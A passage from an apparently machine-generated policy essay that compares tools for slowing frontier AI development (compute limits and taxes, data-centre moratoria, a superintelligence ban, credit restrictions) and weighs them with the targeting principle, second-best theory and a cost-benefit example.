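| Compute limits | Fairly high, though harmless research counts too | Fast for single runs, slower for total research | Easy to raise, with a risk of sudden catch-up | False records, split companies, moving abroad | High, for the same reason |
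| Compute taxes | Medium: rich developers can pay | Medium: companies need time to adjust | Fairly easy: lawmakers can change the rate | False records, moving abroad | Medium: customers pay more, but the state gains revenue |
| Data-centre moratoria | Low: they block all uses | Slow: existing sites keep running | Easy to lift, slow to rebuild | Another state or country | Low among neighbours, high among builders and unions |
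| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Depends on the definition of "precursor" | Fast once in force | Hard: Congress would have to amend it | Development abroad, disputes over definitions | Very high |

### When the best tool is unavailable

Economists generally advise governments to target a harm directly. Jagdish Bhagwati developed this targeting principle for trade policy in the 1960s and 1970s. If a steel mill pollutes a river, a tax on the pollution gives the mill a reason to clean its waste. A tax on steel also reduces pollution, but it burdens clean mills too and gives the polluting mill no reason to clean its waste. A credit restriction is like the tax on steel in that it also burdens firms that aren't causing the harm, but it barely affects the richest AI developers.

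The usual reply is that the best policy may be unavailable. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when a government can't fix one problem in an economy, otherwise ideal policies may no longer be best. So if Congress won't license training runs, restricting credit could in principle be better than doing nothing.

Whether direct rules do better depends on the costs. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that halving a 1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is worth $50 billion a year. A licensing law that achieves this and costs the economy $10 billion a year is clearly worthwhile. A credit restriction that achieves a fifth as much is worth $10 billion a year, so it does more harm than good if it costs $50 billion. The yearly chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 5% for the restriction to be worthwhile.

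The same politics would block most strong financial rules. Regulators would probably need a new law before they could restrict credit enough to slow leading developers, and a Congress willing to pass that law could instead require licenses for training runs.
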